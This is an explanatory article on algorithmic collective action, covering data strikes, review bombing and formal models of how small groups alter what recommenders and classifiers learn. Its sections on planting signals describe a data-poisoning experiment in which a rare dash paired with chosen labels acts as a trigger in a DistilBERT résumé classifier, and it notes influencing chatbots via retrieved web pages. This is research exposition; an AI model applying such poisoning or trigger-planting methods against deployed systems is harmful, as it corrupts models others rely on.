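# Collective user action on ranking and AI systems

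## What it means for users to act together on an algorithm

Algorithmic collective action is a coordinated attempt by a group of people to change the output of an algorithmic system, such as the order of songs on a streaming service, the fare for a ride or the answer of a chatbot. It can work because many of these systems learn from the people who use them. The examples in the Crowd Dynamics Lab's *Algorithmic Collective Action With Two Collectives* (2025) include Taylor Swift fans who organise to promote new versions of her songs, and people who publish favourable articles about themselves so that language models will link their names with good things.

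### How a recommender learns from behaviour

A recommender system uses records of what people did to predict what each user will want, and ranks items accordingly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives the example of someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half the videos and watching the rest for 20 seconds each. That person leaves records on more than half a million videos. The system estimates how likely a user is to engage with an item, and companies define engagement in different ways. YouTube ranks videos by how long it expects a person to watch. Before 2012 it ranked them by clicks, which filled the site with misleading thumbnails. Netflix at first predicted star ratings. The social network X (2026) publishes the code of its For You feed, in which a model estimates the probability of fifteen actions,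 from a like or a reply to a block or a report. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for blocks and reports, and adds up the results.

To predict whether a viewer will watch a video, the system looks at how similar viewers responded to similar videos. It can judge similarity by whom people follow or by their age, language and location, but behaviour matters most. Users count as similar if they engaged with mostly the same posts, and posts count as similar if mostly the same users engaged with them.

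Matrix factorisation, a method made famous by a Netflix competition, shows how one person's rating can affect predictions for strangers. In 2006 Netflix released 100 million ratings by half a million users and offered a million dollars for better predictions, and all the leading entries used the method. It starts with a huge, mostly empty table that has a row for each user and a column for each film. The algorithm finds a set of hidden attributes for each film and a matching set of tastes for each user that together approximate the known ratings, then uses them to fill in the gaps. An attribute might correspond to "funny" or "informative", though nobody has to label it. When a viewer rates a film, the estimate of the film's attributes shifts slightly, and so do the predictions for everyone whose tastes depend on those attributes. Social media platforms have too many posts for this method,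 but many use a related one that represents users and posts as points in an abstract space, with similar ones closer together.

Ranking systems are poor at predicting what any single person will engage with. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts the system recommends, and even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5%. The predictions are much better in the aggregate, which helps a group that wants the system to detect a pattern in its behaviour.

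A hypothetical music service has a million listeners and recommends, beside each singer, the song that the singer's listeners play most. One singer has 20,000 listeners, of whom 1,200 also play song P and 900 play song Q, so the service recommends P. If one more of the singer's listeners starts playing Q, its count rises to 901 and nobody's recommendations change. If a thousand more do, its count rises to 1,900 and Q replaces P for everyone who looks up the singer. Those thousand are 0.1% of the service's users, and 301 would have been enough. But if each of the thousand picks a different song, each of those songs gains only one listener and the service still recommends P.

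A group's effect also depends on where it acts. If a million listeners have rated a famous album and a thousand of them change their rating from one star to five, the average rises by 0.004 of a star. Small groups have the most effect where other people's data are sparse or evenly split. One person acting alone has very little effect anywhere. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, describe an individual's share of the data on a large platform as infinitesimal.

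### The definition and its neighbours

The definition requires a group of people, a rule they have agreed on for their data, and a goal for the system's output. The rule can be as simple as "play this song" or "give this one star", and the agreement can be loose. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites hashtag campaigns as evidence that many people can follow a call without central leadership. Groups that meet the definition can still differ widely. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) describes each group by how it formed, which actions its members can take, how much they know about the model, whose results they want to change, and whether they can measure their success. For example, fans of a small artist may want to reach only listeners with similar taste, while people who object to something the artist said may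 want the artist ranked lower for everybody.

Some definitions also include a good purpose. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Contesting Algorithmic Systems* describes the goal as steering a platform's predictions "toward a common good". It is better to leave the purpose open, because the formal model works equally well for a group that wants to push a rival down the rankings, and a definition that included good intentions would make it impossible to ask which collective actions are legitimate.

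Tuning one's own feed falls outside the definition. *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) collects 96 cases of people responding to algorithms that harmed them, and it classifies individual workarounds separately. One Google Images user expected the results for "wedding" to show only heterosexual couples, so they searched for "lesbian wedding" instead. This solved the user's problem but didn't change the system. Even if a million people mute the same word, each for their own comfort, they share no goal about what others see, although their choices may well end up in the training data.

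Petitions and lawsuits involve a group with a shared goal, but they put pressure on the people who run the system. After protests against algorithm-generated A-level grades, the British authorities replaced them with teachers' grades, and no protester had to alter any data. Joint testing comes closer to acting on the algorithm itself. Twitter users fed pictures to the site's image-cropping tool to test it for racial bias and published what they found, and the company dropped the tool. They coordinated their inputs to gather evidence, but the pressure on the company came from the publicity.

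One person who runs a thousand fake accounts is harder to distinguish from a collective, because the records can be identical to those of a thousand real listeners and the model cannot detect the difference. The difference is the number of people behind the data. Researchers who study the security of machine learning usually assume a single attacker, as Vincent and colleagues observe, and one of their standard cases is shilling, in which someone plants false reviews to promote a product, often for money. Hardt and colleagues call their own approach "decidedly not adversarial" because members of a collective pursue their legitimate interests with data that is theirs to share, though this may not settle the ethical question. In a mixed case, a hundred fans with ten accounts each are a collective of one hundred, whatever share of the data they produce.

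### Engagement pods, review bombs and trends

An engagement pod is a group of people, typically on Instagram, who promise to like and comment on one another's posts so that the ranking system will show those posts more widely. Pod members are acting together on an algorithm even if each cares only about their own posts, because they follow a shared rule that makes sense only as a way to influence the ranking. Friends who like each other's holiday pictures because they enjoy them are not acting together in this sense, even if the clicks look the same.

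Review bombing, in which a crowd gives a game, film or business the lowest rating in protest, may or may not be collective action. If people answer a call to lower the score, all three parts are present, and Karan and colleagues would class the crowd as a "targeted demoter". If thousands of buyers separately leave low ratings because they are furious about the same update, the score drops just as far, but they haven't acted collectively. The scoring rule also limits how far review bombing can lower a score. DeVrio and colleagues describe Booking.com users who manipulated their review scores because they thought the site's formula inflated hotel ratings. The formula could not produce a score below 2.5, however many users coordinated.

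A spontaneous trend is the clearest example of users greatly changing an algorithm's output without acting together. Attention to an event draws more attention, people pass the post on, and within hours the recommender is showing it to strangers. The participants were interested in the event and had agreed on nothing. They start acting together when somebody writes "keep sharing this so that it stays at the top" and others do so for that reason. They then have a rule and a goal, but an outsider who sees only the click records may find no trace of the change. This makes it hard for researchers to count cases, and harder for a company to penalise coordination without penalising popularity.

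Protest that takes the form of data is another difficult case for the definition. Artists on the website DeviantArt posted coordinated "No AI Art" images, which the Workshop on Algorithmic Collective Action, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, lists among its real-world examples. According to the workshop, the artists wanted to voice their grievances to the platform, which makes the posts closer to a petition. They count as action on the algorithm only to the extent that the artists also meant to fill the rankings with them.

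### What a group can do with its data, and when

Vincent and colleagues call the public's power over companies that depend on its data "data leverage", and they describe three ways to use it. One is a data strike, in which people withhold data by leaving a platform, installing privacy tools or deleting their records. People can also strike while still using a platform. For example, an Amazon customer can keep buying but stop writing reviews.

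Users can also alter data, which counts as data poisoning in the framework. Someone who hates pop music might leave a pop playlist running in an empty room so that the service starts to recommend pop to other people who hate it. The term "poisoning" suggests damage, but it also covers shilling, which aims to promote one item and may leave the rest of the system working as well as before. Altering data can have the same effect as withholding it, because a company that detects and deletes false records is left with less data, as it would be after a strike.

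Users' remaining option is to redirect their data to a competitor or another organisation they prefer, which is known as conscious data contribution. The simplest form is switching to a new search engine. A small group can have more effect this way than by striking, because extra data improve a model less as its dataset grows. The records of a thousand people are 0.1% of the data held by a service with a million users, but they would double the data held by a newcomer with a thousand.

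The framework was designed for putting pressure on companies, so it differs slightly from algorithmic collective action. A striker may want a new privacy policy and care about the quality of recommendations only as leverage, whereas fans who stream a song on repeat want the song to rise and demand nothing of the company. The Common Ground Workshop's *Taxonomy of Collective Action in Algorithmic Systems* (2026) makes a sharper distinction, placing all three levers under "opt-out" and reserving algorithmic collective action for attempts to change how a system behaves. The distinction does not hold well even in the taxonomy, which classes AdNauseam, a browser extension that clicks on every advertisement to spoil the user's profile, as an attempt to change the system's behaviour, although it is clearly data poisoning, one of the three levers.

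Collective actions also differ in when the data take effect. Action on training data changes the model itself, so the group has to wait until the company trains on the new data, but the effect can last after members return to their usual habits. Action on a system already in use changes its inputs and leaves the model alone. For example, Uber and Lyft drivers who thought fares were too low agreed to switch off their apps at the same time. The software detected what looked like a shortage of drivers, and fares rose. This required no retraining, and such an effect fades once the drivers are back online. The #DeclineNow campaign, in which DoorDash delivery drivers jointly turned down low-paying orders, is another example of action on a system in use. So are attempts to influence a chatbot through retrieval, its fetching of current web pages to answer a question, because a new page can change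 the answer without retraining.

Some strategies need both moments. In the main experiment of Hardt and colleagues, a group of freelancers puts an unusual character into the résumés used to train a model, and the benefit comes later, when the trained model processes a new résumé containing the same character. In many recommenders, the two moments overlap. The model behind X's feed takes a user's recent likes and replies as input each time it ranks posts, so a burst of likes can change that user's own feed at once. To change strangers' feeds, those likes mostly have to become part of the model's training data. The invented music service above has no separate training, only a running count.

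### Where the idea came from

The theory of collective action long predates recommender systems. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people who would all gain from a common effort may still fail to make it, because each does better by leaving the work to others. Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver examined how many contributors an effort needs in *The Critical Mass in Collective Action* (1993). Computing researchers came to the subject through online protest and the idea that clicks and ratings are a kind of labour. In 2019 Vincent, Hecht and Sen tested data strikes in simulation, and the data leverage framework followed in 2021.

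There was no way to calculate how large a group must be until February 2023, when Hardt and colleagues introduced a formal model of a collective facing a company's learning algorithm. The field has since been known as "algorithmic collective action". Other researchers looked for cases. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Living artefact of collective action cases* started with 30, gathered from forums, Facebook groups, newspapers and the scientific literature, and is open to additions.

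The 2025 workshop at NeurIPS was the first devoted to the subject. It accepted about forty papers, on topics including data poisoning by trans people against surveillance and the promotion of items in recommenders. Some of the papers, such as those on collusion between bidding programs in auctions and benchmarks for parliamentary debate, have little to do with users and their data. Before the workshop, most of the theory had considered one group acting alone. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, presented there, starts from the observation that real campaigns tend to be decentralised and split among several groups. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* continued that work in May 2026.

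## How few people can change what a model learns

In the formal model of Hardt and colleagues, a collective needs to make up about 1% of the people in the training data under favourable conditions. In their experiment, less than half that share was enough. The required size depends heavily on what the group wants the system to learn and on which parts of their data the members can change.

### The model

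The platform trains a classifier, a program that assigns a label to each case it receives. It might read a freelancer's résumé, for example, and assign the label "web developer". Each person supplies one data point, which consists of features x (the text of the résumé) and a label y (the skill). The distribution P0 describes these data points when everybody behaves as usual. A fraction α of the people then form a collective and alter their data by an agreed rule, the strategy h. If P* is the distribution of their altered data, the platform trains on the mixture

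P = αP* + (1−α)P0.

With α = 0.02, one data point in fifty follows the collective's rule. The platform uses the mixture unchanged and chooses the classifier f that predicts best on it.

S(α) is the success of a collective of size α. For classifiers, it is a probability whose exact definition depends on the collective's goal. The critical mass for a target level S* is the smallest α at which some strategy achieves S(α) ≥ S*.

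### Planting a signal

Suppose the group wants the classifier to give a chosen label y* to anything that carries a certain mark, such as odd formatting in a résumé or a watermark that viewers of a video can't see. Hardt and colleagues write g(x) for a case x after somebody has added the mark. Success is the probability that a random person from the ordinary population would receive the label y* after adding it:

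S(α) = Pr[f(g(x)) = y*].

The strategy is simple. Every member adds the mark and changes their own label to y*, whatever it was before.

How well this works depends on the competition from everybody else's data. The rarity of the signal, ξ, is the share of ordinary data that already carries the mark. The gap Δ measures how far y* trails the most likely label among ordinary cases with the mark, taking the case where it trails furthest. It is 0 if y* is already the most likely label everywhere. It is 1 if some of these cases never have the label y* and always have the same other label. For a perfect classifier, the collective is sure of

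S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1−α)/α) · Δ · ξ.

The bound comes from comparing two weights for each marked case x. The members contribute αP*(x) in favour of y*, while the rest of the population favours the strongest rival label over y* by at most (1−α)P0(x)Δ. The classifier chooses y* wherever the members' contribution is larger.

If 1,000 people out of 100,000 join, with ξ = 0.001 and Δ = 1, their résumés all carry the mark and the label y*. About 99 of the other 99,000 résumés carry the mark by chance, and in the worst case they all have the same rival label. A perfect classifier gives each kind of marked résumé its most common label, so these 99 can override the members' label only for kinds where they are at least as numerous as the members' résumés. Even if they are distributed in the most damaging way, they can match only 99 of the members' 1,000 résumés. The collective therefore succeeds in at least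 90.1% of cases with 1% of the population.

Rearranging the bound gives a critical mass of at most Δξ / (1 − S* + Δξ). With Δ = 1 and a perfect classifier, the following collective sizes are enough:

| Ordinary data that already carries the mark (ξ) | Size for 90% success | Size for 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 91% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

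These sizes guarantee success, but a smaller group may also succeed. The required size depends on the gap Δ multiplied by how common the mark already is, so reducing either by the same factor helps equally. If Δ were 0.2 instead of 1 and 0.1% of people already carried the mark, 0.2% of the population would be enough for 90% success.

Real classifiers are imperfect, and the model allows for this with the suboptimality ε. A classifier with suboptimality ε makes the choices that would be best for some set of probabilities within a distance ε of the true ones. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. As published in 2023, the theorem of Hardt and colleagues subtracted a fixed penalty for this:

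S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1−α)/α) · Δ · ξ − ε/(1−ε).

They corrected the theorem in a revision of August 2024, which thanks Etienne Gauthier for finding the mistake. The corrected bound is

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1−α)/α) · [((1−ε)Δ + ε)/(1−2ε)] · ξ.

The two formulas give the same results when ε = 0, so the figures in the table don't change. With ε = 0.1, the 2023 formula subtracts 0.11 at any group size, so no collective could be sure of 90% success. In the corrected formula, the effect of ε is proportional to ξ, and the critical mass in the résumé example rises only from 1% to 1.2%. But the correction requires a stricter definition of ε, under which the classifier must be close to optimal on every marked case and not only over the data as a whole.

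In both versions, a well-trained classifier is easier to influence than a poor one, because the link between the mark and the label is a real pattern in the training data and a good classifier learns it.

### When people can't change their labels

Adding a mark is usually easy, but somebody else may control the label. A freelancer can reformat a résumé but have no say over which skills a client confirms. Hardt and colleagues therefore analyse a strategy that changes only features. Members who already have the label y* add the mark, and the other members leave their data unchanged.

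This works only if the target label turns up among all kinds of people. Let p be the smallest probability of y* for any set of features in the ordinary population. Against a perfect classifier, success is then at least

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1−p)/(pα)) · ξ.

For 90% success with ξ = 0.001, a collective needs 1% of the population if p is 0.5, 9% if p is 0.1, and 99% if p is 0.01. If the label never occurs for some kind of résumé, the bound guarantees nothing. But if p is reasonably large for 99% of the population, the collective can still apply the bound to them and accept that it may fail for the other 1%.

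Under the original strategy, members who lack the target label do nothing, and a few may carry the mark by chance. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) proposes that these members change their features so that none of them carries the mark, which ensures that nobody in the group pairs it with another label.

### Erasing a signal

A collective may instead want the classifier to ignore something. Video makers might not want the length of a video to affect its ranking, or applicants might want a decision not to depend on their sex. Here g(x) is the case with the unwanted information removed, for example by setting the length to zero, and success is the probability that this makes no difference to the prediction:

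S(α) = Pr[f(x) = f(g(x))].

Members change only their labels. Each one picks the label that is most likely given g(x) alone. If long videos are usually labeled "high quality" but similar videos of all lengths are mostly labeled "average", a member with a long video would label it "average".

The obstacle is now how much the unwanted feature really says about the label. Hardt and colleagues measure this by τ, the largest change in any label's probability when the feature disappears, averaged over the population. The bound is

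S(α) ≥ 1 − (2(1−α)/α) · τ − ε/((1−ε)α).

With a perfect classifier and a target of 90%, a group needs about 2% of the population if τ is 0.001, 17% if it is 0.01 and 67% if it is 0.1. Imperfect training does much more harm here than in planting, because the penalty for it is divided by α. With τ = 0.01, a suboptimality of 0.01 raises the requirement from 17% to 25%. A small group can thus erase a feature that hardly matters to the label, but the features that people most want to remove may be the informative ones.

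Erasure also requires knowledge that planting doesn't. To choose their new labels, members have to know which labels are likely in the whole population given g(x). No single user can see this, but a group can estimate it by pooling its members' data, and a larger group can estimate it better.

### Moving the whole model

Hardt and colleagues also consider collectives that want to change the model itself. A model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that determine its predictions. The company chooses them to minimise the average loss, a measure of error on the training data. The collective wants the company to choose a particular set of parameters, θ*.

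If the loss is convex, roughly the shape of a bowl, training stops where the average slope (the gradient) is zero. At the target model θ*, the average gradient of the ordinary data has size G0. The members submit data whose gradient has size G1 and points in exactly the opposite direction, and with enough members the two cancel. The critical mass, as a share of the population, is at most G0/(G0 + G1). If G1 is nine times G0, 10% of the population is enough. Models that are already nearly optimal for the ordinary data take fewer members to reach because G0 is small.

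Neural networks generally have losses with many hills and valleys, and companies train them by gradient descent, in many small downhill steps. The corresponding theorem assumes that the members can see the model after each step and choose new data before the next. They can then move the model to any target if they can counteract the ordinary data's push at every point along the way. The remaining distance to the target shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step.

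This is a far stronger assumption than the ones about planting. Users of a ranking system rarely see its parameters and can't resubmit their histories thousands of times during training. Federated learning, in which participants' devices compute the updates to a shared model, comes closest to meeting the assumption.

### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested planting on 29,783 résumés from a major freelancing platform. They trained DistilBERT, a small general-purpose language model, on 25,000 of them to predict up to ten software and IT skills for each person, and kept the rest for testing. The dataset's creators had taken the skill labels from the opening of each résumé, so the researchers cut the first 20 words to make the task more realistic. Without a collective, the model got about 97% of its yes-or-no decisions about skills right.

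The mark was a small dash that the résumés did not otherwise use, inserted every 20 words. The researchers added it to a random fraction of the training résumés and trained the model. They then added the dash to all the test résumés and measured how often the model predicted the target skill. They did this for three skills and many group sizes, in more than 2,000 training runs.

Changing both the text and the label made the model predict the target skill almost every time, with well under 0.5% of the training data altered (fewer than 125 résumés). Changing only the text, and only in résumés that already had the target skill, required altering about 10% of those résumés. That came to roughly 275 résumés for database administrators (11% of the dataset), 575 for web developers (23%) and 1,250 for software developers (50%).

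Even at those sizes, the text-only strategy reliably got the target skill onto the model's list of predictions for a résumé but did not consistently get it ranked first. A freelancer competing for the top place in a search would gain little from just being on the list.

Hardt and colleagues suspected that p was too small. Some résumés so clearly describe a web developer that similar résumés hardly ever carry the label "database administrator". To test this, they gave random labels to part of the training data, so that every kind of résumé had a real chance of carrying the target label. Even a small share of random labels greatly improved the collective's control over the model's top prediction.

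Other variations also agreed with the theory. Both strategies worked better when the model made more passes over the training data, which brings it closer to optimal. As the researchers expected, placing a dash every 10 words or every 50 made little difference, because a mark that nobody else uses is equally rare either way.

The experiment is close to a best case for the collective. The mark was practically unique, and unused marks are easy to find in this setting because thousands of the 30,522 tokens (words, fragments and symbols) that DistilBERT recognises never occur in the résumés. The simulated company also didn't clean the text. A routine step that deleted unusual characters would have removed the dash and the collective's influence with it. The researchers didn't have to recruit anybody, because they edited the files themselves. On a platform with ten million users, 0.5% would be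 50,000 people.

The number of people needed may not grow in proportion to the platform's size. Hardt and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Naren Manoj and Avrim Blum that a fixed number of altered data points can be enough when there are only two labels and the model has the capacity to memorise unusual examples.

### Estimating the chances in advance

A group deciding whether to act doesn't know ξ, Δ or τ, and altering data may put its members at risk. Gauthier and colleagues worked out how members can calculate a guarantee before they change anything. The members pool their unaltered records and treat them as a sample of the whole population. For each combination of features that the signal covers, they compare how often it will appear in their altered data with how far the strongest rival label leads the target label among ordinary users. They subtract margins for sampling error and for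 the classifier's imperfection, then count the combinations where the first figure is still larger. They need only their own data, the platform's total number of users and an allowance for ε.

The basic margin for a sample of k records is √(log(1/δ)/(2k)), where δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. At a risk of 5%, the margin for a single estimate is about 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 records and 0.39 with 100,000. The full calculation needs wider margins because it involves many estimates at once.

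A collective's absolute size matters as well as its share of the population. Gauthier and colleagues compared simulated platforms with 500,000, one million and two million users, and found that the same percentage of members gave a stronger guarantee of success on the larger platforms. They conclude that large platforms may be more vulnerable, though this doesn't account for the difficulty of recruiting so many people. In one simulation in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, a collective needed 31,000 to 36,000 records to guarantee even 10% success, and this number hardly changed with the combined size of the groups.

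These guarantees are cautious, so a collective that waited for one would often wait too long. The main simulation involved a million car evaluations and a group that wanted certain SUVs to be rated "Poor". The group needed about 10% of all users for a guarantee, but just under 5% was enough in practice. When the target was "Excellent", already the most common rating for these SUVs, the platform predicted it without any action, yet a small group still couldn't obtain a guarantee.

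The signal in the simulation fixed every feature of the SUVs except the country of manufacture, so each country formed a separate combination with its own threshold for how large the group had to be to change it. The calculated guarantee of success therefore rose in steps as the group grew, with a jump each time it passed another threshold. The bound of Hardt and colleagues gives a smooth curve because it treats the signal as a single block. With unlimited data, it is also weaker than the newer bound.

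Gauthier and colleagues added a further goal, unplanting, which means preventing the classifier from linking a signal with a certain label. For example, a group might only want the SUVs to be rated something other than "Excellent". Its best strategy is to promote the runner-up label for each combination, and in the simulation the records of 2,000 members were enough to identify the runners-up well. The guarantee again required about 10% of users, but about 3% were enough in practice. Preventing an "Excellent" rating took fewer people than replacing it with "Poor", because a label that is already popular needs less added support to overtake the leading one.

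### Erasing group membership to make a classifier fairer

The 2023 experiment tested only planting. In *Fairness for the People, by the People* (2025), Ben-Dov, Samadi and colleagues developed what they describe as the first practical algorithm for erasure and used it to counter discrimination. They consider a company whose classifier treats a minority worse. The company has little reason to fix this because fairer training usually reduces accuracy. One of their examples is a recruitment firm whose software recognises skills from degrees but misses those that minority applicants learned on the job.

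Participants want to erase the signal of minority membership. In theory, each should report the label they would have received as a member of the majority, but nobody can observe that label. Ben-Dov and colleagues estimate it using one of three scores, each computed from the data of majority members. The first is the probability of a positive label, as predicted by a model trained only on majority data. The second is the number of positive labels among the participant's nearest neighbours in the majority. The third is based on the distance to the nearest majority members with a positive label. Whichever score is used, the highest-scoring participants with a negative label switch to a positive one.

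Unfairness here is the average of two differences between the groups, one in the rate of correct positive predictions and the other in the rate of false positives. Zero means the groups fare equally on both. In an illustrative example, a small number of label changes reduced unfairness by more than 75% and barely increased the error. A poster by Ben-Dov and colleagues shows unfairness falling from 0.13 to 0.03 while the error rate stays at 0.15.

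They then ran tests on six public datasets, including records of criminal defendants, census data on income and online comments. Fairness improved as more of the minority took part, but the gains levelled off at about 20–30% participation. Choosing whose labels to change was generally more efficient than changing labels at random. The choice required little information, since data from ten majority members gave almost the same trade-off between fairness and error as data from all of them. Beyond a certain number of changes, the fairness gap widened again because the unfairness began to fall on the majority.

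A minority acting alone generally can't achieve perfect fairness. Ben-Dov and colleagues analyse a stylised population in which the fairness gap approaches 0.5 instead of zero when every minority member with a negative label switches to a positive one. In their experiments, methods available to the company could eliminate the gap, but only with a large increase in error. When the error stayed close to its original level, the collective did about as well as the company could.

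Wrong guesses about the labels also weaken the guarantee. If a fraction ρ of the guesses are wrong, the τ term in the erasure bound grows by a factor of 1/(1−2ρ), so it doubles when a quarter are wrong. The method may also fail if the groups qualify in different ways. If managers from the majority have degrees and managers from the minority have experience, the label of a similar majority member gives little guidance.

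The experiments assume that people control their own labels, which is unrealistic for some of the data. For example, the label for criminal defendants records whether they reoffended, and defendants can't change it. Some of the applications that Ben-Dov and colleagues suggest are more plausible. Patients who tend to understate their symptoms could consistently report that they are still in pain, and speakers of a minority language could flag slurs that a moderation system misses. The new label may also be more accurate in these cases, which is harder to say when somebody switches a label only because of a high score.

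### Where the assumptions fail

The model's members are a random sample of the population, but people who join a campaign usually have something in common. As Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge, opponents of SUVs probably contribute fewer records about SUVs, so their pooled data would be least informative about the vehicles they want to affect. Planting has a related problem. If only web developers join, no nurse's résumé in the training data carries the mark, and the theorem guarantees nothing for nurses. Some language models might still learn to respond to the mark in any text.

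A collective can also be smaller if it recruits only people who already have the right label. In the text-only résumé experiment, 10% of the database administrators were enough, which is about 1% of the dataset. A group recruited at random would need 10% of everybody to include as many database administrators, which would make it nine times as large.

Each person in the model also contributes one data point. On a real platform, heavy users supply far more data than occasional ones, so α is better understood as a share of the data. The theorems apply to a collective that has already formed, although Hardt and colleagues separately derive a simple condition for when the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks.

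Whether the platform will train on the collective's data is a larger uncertainty. *Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, 2026) points out that existing methods work only if the provider retrains on the altered data, which users may be unable to make it do. If a company uses a model trained before the collective acted, or trains on data from elsewhere, none of the training data comes from the collective, however many people join.

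Even a company that retrains could filter out suspicious records or use a training method that gives small groups less weight. Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, found that a collective's effective size depends strongly on the learning algorithm. A very small group can succeed by using a rare mark that always occurs with the same label, but a company that looks for this pattern can easily find it.

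Finally, planting a signal helps only people who include it in what the system evaluates. A freelancer who supported the campaign gets no benefit if they later submit a résumé without the dash. Outsiders who learn about the dash can use it and benefit fully. Members therefore have to tell the intended beneficiaries about the signal and keep it from everyone else, possibly for as long as the model stays in use.

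A collective can avoid this by choosing a signal that the beneficiaries already have. Hardt and colleagues mention an altruistic version in which the signal is membership of a vulnerable group, and the collective teaches the classifier to give that group a better outcome. People in the group then need no mark and no instructions. But ξ is now the group's share of the population, and a group that makes up 1% of the population is ten times as common as the mark in the earlier example. With Δ = 1, the collective size that guarantees 90% success rises from 1% to 9%. Erasure by relabelling also requires nothing of the beneficiaries when the classifier is applied to them, because the collective changes only the labels in the training data and everybody's features stay as they are.

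## Raising an item in a recommender system

Unlike a classifier, which labels every case, a recommender picks a few items from a catalogue that may hold millions. A group that wants to promote a song or a book has to get it onto these short lists ahead of many competitors. Researchers have studied whether fans can do this by adding a song to playlists they own, and whether mainstream users can do it by engaging with niche content that the recommender neglects. The experiments on both methods, and a third study that compared several recommenders, used simulations with old data and did not test a live platform.

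### Adding one song to a playlist

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) studies fans who want a streaming service to recommend a new song. Such services can continue a playlist automatically by recommending songs to follow those already in it. The model that does this represents each song as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Taking the songs' order into account, it combines the embeddings of the songs in a playlist into one embedding for the playlist. It then calculates how similar every other song is to the playlist and recommends the K most similar. To train the model, the company splits existing playlists in two and adjusts the numbers until songs score highly after the kinds of songs they usually follow.

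Each fan inserts the new song once into a playlist and changes nothing else. This keeps the playlists enjoyable and, unlike shilling attacks, requires no fake accounts. The fans only have to decide where to put the song. The model learns to link it with the songs that come before it, so its position affects which listeners will later have it recommended to them.

If members change a share α of the playlists, their success S(α) is the share of ordinary playlists for which the model recommends the song. The amplification compares this with their effort:

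Amp(α) = (S(α) − S(0)) / α.

For a new song, S(0) is zero, so an amplification of 1 means a song added to 1% of the playlists gets recommended for 1% of playlists. An amplification of 0 means the campaign had no effect.

### Why the position matters

One reason is that the system recommends only the top K items. Suppose a service recommends 50 songs, and the song in fiftieth place for a certain kind of playlist has followed such playlists 20 times in the training data. A new song that has followed them 19 times is never recommended for them, but with two more placements it is recommended every time. Fans who spread their placements over many kinds of playlist may fall just short of the cut-off for all of them, while the same number of placements concentrated on a few kinds could pass it.

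The first strategy of Baumann and Mendler-Dünner uses this by concentrating the group's effort. Members pool their playlists, find the song that occurs most often and insert the new song directly before it. They repeat this with the remaining playlists until they have used them all. This is meant to link the new song with groups of similar playlists, those in which a particular hit would come next. In a separate test with three hits and a cut-off of 50 songs, the strategy was very effective at getting the new song recommended for the targeted playlists, while inserting it at random positions in the same playlists generally failed.

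The other reason is that some contexts have very little competing data. Nearly half of the tracks in the playlist data occur only once. The data hold almost no evidence about what should follow such a track, so placing the new song after it once may be enough to outweigh that evidence. After a hit, the new song would compete with everything that other people have put there. In the second strategy, each member therefore inserts the new song right after the least popular song in their playlist. Few other playlists contain the same rare track, so most of the gain presumably comes from playlists that the model represents as similar.

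### The test on Deezer's model

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner used a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to all its users. They trained it on a million playlists that Spotify users in the United States created between 2010 and 2017. For each test, they picked random playlists to represent the collective, inserted the song, trained the model and checked its recommendations for 10,000 playlists they had held back.

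Placing the song after rare tracks produced an amplification of up to 25. The researchers report this figure for collectives with as few as 60 playlists in their introduction, but for 0.025% of the data, or about 250 playlists, in their detailed results. An ordinary song that appears as often in the training data gets about one fortieth as many recommendations as the promoted song.

Placement without a strategy did little for small groups. When every member put the song in the same position, such as first, second or sixth, the amplification was zero at all the sizes tested. Random positions also produced no amplification with about 200 playlists. With about 1,000, they produced an average amplification of 3.4, but the results varied too much between runs for a group to rely on them. Even the fans who used random positions had all agreed on the song.

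Placing the song before hits became effective only when the group made up about 0.1% of the data, enough to compete with the existing patterns. It then outperformed the rare-track strategy, and at 2% of the data it still had an amplification of about 10.

### From amplification to recommendations

A large amplification can still mean few recommendations, because it is a ratio. Multiplying it by the group's share of the data gives the share of playlists for which the model recommends the song:

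| Playlists changed | Share of the data | Amplification | Recommended for, out of 10,000 playlists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.006% | up to 25 | up to 15 |
| 200 | 0.02% | 23 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 16 | 164 |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 11 | 215 |
| 20,000 | 2% | 10 | 2,000 |

The first four rows use the rare-track strategy and the last uses hits. The smallest group has the highest ratio but the fewest recommendations. Its song gets only 15, though an average song found in 60 playlists would get fewer than one. As a group grows, each additional playlist adds less, but the song still reaches more listeners.

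Listeners may not play a song that is recommended to them. As an example of the possible benefit, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner describe an artist who earns $40 from 10,000 streams and would earn $1,000 if streams increased 25-fold. They call the example purely illustrative, and it assumes that streams grow in proportion to recommendations.

The figure of 60 playlists also depends on the size of the dataset. On a service with a billion playlists, the same share would be 60,000.

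### What the fans need to know

Neither strategy requires access to the model. The strategy that uses hits only requires members to count the songs in their own playlists, perhaps with a shared app. The strategy that uses rare tracks is harder because it depends on how often each song occurs in all the training data, which only the company knows.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tested how well a collective could do with estimates. A collective that had 1% of the playlists and could see another 1% of the data achieved about 30% of the amplification it would have had with full information. With Spotify's public stream counts, it achieved over 85%, even though the counts were from 2024, at least seven years after the playlists were made. A collective a tenth the size achieved about half.

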